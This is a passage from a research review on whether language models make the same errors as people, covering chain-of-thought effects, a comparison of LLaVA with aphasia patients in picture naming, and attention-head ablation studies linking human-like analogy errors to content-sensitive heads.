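Chain of thought can restore an answer that a model can't give directly, as it did for the Gemma model without its strongest relational heads. An error profile from direct answers may therefore not apply to the same model when it reasons in writing.

The prompt can raise or lower the number of errors a model makes, and perhaps change which kinds it makes. When Tan and colleagues asked a very small Qwen model to reason step by step, its arithmetic score rose from 30% to 57%, but its vocabulary score fell from 72% to 48%. The vocabulary score rose to 84% when the prompt also included a clearer layout and hints.

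It is best to treat direct and written answers as two solvers and report a profile for each, because pooling them would hide how writing changes the errors. For example, if the model stops answering "pencil" when it writes but still answers "weight", writing has helped it set aside associations but not complete the relation.

### Similar errors can have different causes

In *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, Donvito and Lieto (2026) argue that matching people's behavior doesn't make a program a good model of how people think, just as an airplane flies like a bird but works differently. Their scheme counts errors and response times similar to people's as evidence, along with the program's internal structure and the range of tasks it covers.

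In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared how 88 patients with aphasia (a loss of language after brain damage) and LLaVA 1.6, an older vision-language model, named 175 pictures. They damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights. The model chooses between words by meaning but has no representation of how words sound. Before looking at the patients' data, they therefore predicted that the model would make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as patients, but that errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", would not match in this way.

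The researchers sorted responses into eight categories, including correct answers. For six categories, the pictures that most often drew that response from patients tended to draw it from the model too (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). As the researchers predicted, the exceptions were sound-based errors like "mat" (0.11) and invented words unrelated to the right one (0.08). The design is strongest here because they derived the expected mismatch from something the model lacks. But the evidence is less clear than the six-to-two split suggests, because they had made no firm prediction for two of the six, and the confidence intervals for errors of meaning and errors of sound overlap.

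The same data show that two profiles can be very similar even when their most common errors differ. The patients' and the model's profiles for individual pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 (the maximum is 1), but the patients' most common type of error, leaving aside failures to respond, never matched the model's. Yang and colleagues attribute the high similarity to the same pictures being hard for both.

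Agreement on a specific type of error can also mislead, because even the same error on the same problem may have different causes. Patients and the model both produced nonwords that resembled the right word, and did so on many of the same pictures. The researchers think the patients fail to assemble the sounds of complex words, while the model fails earlier, when it selects a meaning.

### When the shared errors come from content

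Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the mechanism behind errors that models share with people. Across problem types, the accuracy of 142 people correlated at 0.89 with the scores of Gemma-4-12B, the model that best matched them. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a problem wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when it was repeated, so people's errors were not just lapses of attention. The similarity between people and models remained after the researchers controlled for how common the wording was and how unlikely it was according to GPT-2, an older language model.

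To find out what produced these errors, the researchers wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed a relation that mattered, such as "north of" to "south of", and three changed only the content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. The researchers then copied the activity of one attention head at a time from each variant into the original problem. They classified a head as abstract if this affected the answer mainly when the relation had changed, and as content-sensitive if it affected the answer mainly when the content had changed.

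The model had both abstract heads and content-sensitive heads, which respond to the fillers. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the most abstract heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The result held on average across 15 models. Errors like people's are therefore poor evidence that a model uses abstract relations, since in these models they depended mostly on the content-sensitive heads.

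Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so some of the lost similarity may come from general damage. A fairer comparison would switch off sets of heads that lower accuracy by the same amount and check which set changes the errors most.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people, too, reason about everyday situations largely by matching patterns. The evidence for people is less direct because it doesn't come from disabling parts of the brain, and the aphasia study is a reminder that shared errors needn't have a shared cause. The conclusion also doesn't extend easily to the strongest models. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87% and 90% of the problems right, compared with 71% for people, and their answers resembled people's less. The researchers couldn't examine these models' internal activity, so we don't know whether the models avoided people's errors by using more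 abstract relations or by matching patterns better.
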